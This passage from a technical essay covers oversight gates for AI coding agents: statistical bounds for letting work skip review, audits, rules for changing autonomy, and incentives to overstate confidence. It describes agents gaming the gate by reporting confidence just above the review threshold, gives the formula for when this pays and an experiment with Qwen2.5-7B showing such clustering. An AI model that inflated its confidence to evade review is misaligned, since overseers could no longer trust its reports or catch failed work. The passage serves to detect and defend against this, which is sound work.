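The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the past actions and the next one were equally likely to come in any order. Under that assumption, the chance that the next action is both harmful and executed is at most $\alpha$, averaged over possible samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), which uses a related method to certify agents' answers, notes that $\alpha$ can't be less than $1/(n+1)$. A 5% limit therefore needs at least 19 outcomes. That is far fewer than 59 because the guarantee holds only on average, so an unlucky sample can produce a gate that exceeds the limit.

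It also covers a different quantity from the one in the cost-loss model. If a gate executes 10% of proposed actions, half of those could be harmful and the gate would still meet a 5% limit, because the limit applies to the share of all proposals that are both harmful and executed. Feng and colleagues write that a 1% limit keeps harmful actions to 1% of autonomous ones on average, but their formula doesn't guarantee that.

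Zhang and colleagues controlled the harm rate among executed actions with high probability. Their method adds a margin for chance to the observed rate and requires independent actions, so they used one action from each attempt. Even with 40,000 such actions, the method couldn't certify a limit below 1.4%, although the unrestricted policy's true rate was about 0.5%. The margin works for any loss between 0 and 1, but the exact binomial bound is tighter when each outcome is simply a success or a failure.

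All these methods are less reliable when an agent keeps changing or somebody keeps checking the results. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, handle this with a running score for each possible cut-off, similar to the one described earlier. Their method bounds the error rate among released actions at all times, with an allowance that shrinks as actions accumulate. The proof assumes that model updates depend only on the past and that risk rises steadily with the score. They designed the method for models trained on automatically checkable work, so it would probably react slowly where outcomes take 30 days.

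For a 5% limit, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Fewest outcomes needed, all successful | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 59 | Failure rate of passed work |
| Running score aimed at 1% failures | 73 | The same, however often the team checks |
| Bayesian expected loss | 11 to 71 | Expected cost, given the prior |
| Conformal risk control | 19 | Average share of all work that passes and fails |

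With only three labels, the upper bound is a good default for deciding whether an agent may act unreviewed. The Bayesian rule seems reasonable when failures are minor and easy to reverse.

No guarantee helps if the graded sample doesn't represent the work the gate will pass. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulated this with samples of 100,000. Each proposed update made an agent worse by 0.10, but the grader overrated it by 0.25. An unrepresentative calibration sample put the grader's error at 0.05, so after correction the harmful updates appeared to improve the agent by 0.10. At least one harmful update got through in each of the 3,000 simulated runs.

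### Widening, narrowing and suspending autonomy

An operator should write the rules for changing an agent's autonomy before it has any. For the coding agent, they might be:

| Decision | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Widen | For one type of task, the upper bound falls to the limit or below, on a sample whose size the team fixed in advance. | High-confidence changes of that type skip review, a tenth of them at first. |
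| Narrow | The running score for that type reaches 20. | That type goes back to full review. |
| Suspend | The agent exceeds its permissions, the random audit stops or a new record begins. | The team reviews everything. |

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines widening as any change that would allow a request the old rules would have refused, such as raising a spending limit or dropping an approval step. It requires evidence for every such change. It also keeps the history of past permissions where the agent can't supply it.

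*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes separate levels of autonomy for each skill. The agent earns promotion on batches of work that don't overlap, so the same outputs can't count twice. It loses its level automatically if people have to correct too much of its work. This has a weakness at the highest level. People intervene there only in exceptional cases, so the correction rate will fall simply because fewer people are looking.

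A continuing random audit of unreviewed work avoids this problem. Suppose 500 high-confidence changes a month skip review and 2% fail. Skipping review saves $6,000 a month, and auditing a random 50 of them at $20 each costs $1,000. If the failure rate jumps to 15%, a running score designed to detect that rate will raise the alarm after about 43 audited changes on average. By then, about 65 of roughly 430 changes will have failed. Auditing only ten a month would save another $800 but allow roughly 320 failures before the alarm. Both failure counts will be higher if the audit has to wait for outcomes.

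Model upgrades are harder to handle. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for tracking the evidence behind coding agents' claims, would lower an agent's autonomy if an upgrade made its results worse. Suspending autonomy at every upgrade is safer, but a team that grades ten changes a month needs six months to collect 59 outcomes, and a new model may arrive before then. The team can shorten the wait by running the new version on old tasks in a copy of the system, or by giving the old version's outcomes partial weight.

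### When passing the gate pays

An agent that gains something by passing the gate has a reason to say "high". The Brier reward in Hathidara's training is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honesty earns the most. Suppose the training also adds a bonus $b$ whenever the stated confidence $c$ reaches the gate's threshold $t$. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 + b\,\mathbf{1}[c \ge t]$$

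where the last factor is 1 if the confidence reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. When $p$ is below $t$, an honest report earns no bonus. Reporting exactly $t$ earns the bonus and costs $(t-p)^2$ in accuracy, so exaggeration pays when

$$b > (t-p)^2$$

With a threshold of 95% and a bonus of 0.1, an agent gains on average by reporting 95% on every task whose true chance of success is between about 63% and 95%.

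*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* proves that raising the threshold can undo the exaggeration if the bonus is small and the same for every task. To pass only work with at least a 95% chance of success, the operator would set the threshold at $0.95 + \sqrt{b}$, where $b$ is the bonus. A bonus of 0.001 puts the threshold at about 98%. But if the bonus exceeds 0.0025, the formula gives a threshold above 100%. Some tasks below the intended limit will then pass at any usable threshold, because the agent gains by reporting 100% for them.

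In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding confidence above a threshold favored attempts that reported confidence just above it. For each of 100 tasks, a program picked the attempt with the highest reward from up to 32, and the reward included a bonus for confidence above the threshold. When the threshold was 70%, the program's picks on tasks where the model's true success rate was below 70% reported confidence between 70% and 80% in 66% of cases, compared with 19% without selection. With no bonus, selection halved the Brier score (lower is better), so picking the best attempt isn't harmful in itself. The experiment didn't train the model, so it doesn't show how quickly an agent would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

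An operator who logs the agent's probabilities can check for exaggerated confidence by looking for a cluster of values just above the threshold for skipping review. Models' preference for round numbers can also produce a cluster, so the operator should compare the values with those from before the threshold was introduced. If the agent gives only labels, the operator has to rely on the audit, where exaggeration would show up as a higher failure rate among items labeled high confidence.

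Proper scoring rules help, but they reward honesty only as long as nothing else depends on the report, and they don't give an agent knowledge it lacks. In one of Hathidara's experiments, which used recorded attempts at online shopping tasks, six ways of rewarding accurate confidence gave AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88, compared with 0.56 for rewarding only task success. Not all six were proper scoring rules, so the exact formula seems to matter less than rewarding accurate confidence at all. These results may overstate how well the method works, because the step number and output length predicted success with an AUROC of 0.80.

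A stronger remedy is to have a separate model report the confidence, without rewarding that model when the work passes the gate. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the separate model must also estimate accurately how likely the work is to succeed. The reviewing agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested had no stake in approval and were still badly overconfident.

Operators can create the same incentive without training anything. If a team tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the one that gets the most work through without review, it may be choosing the most overconfident version. The team should compare versions by the cost of reviews plus the losses that a random audit finds.
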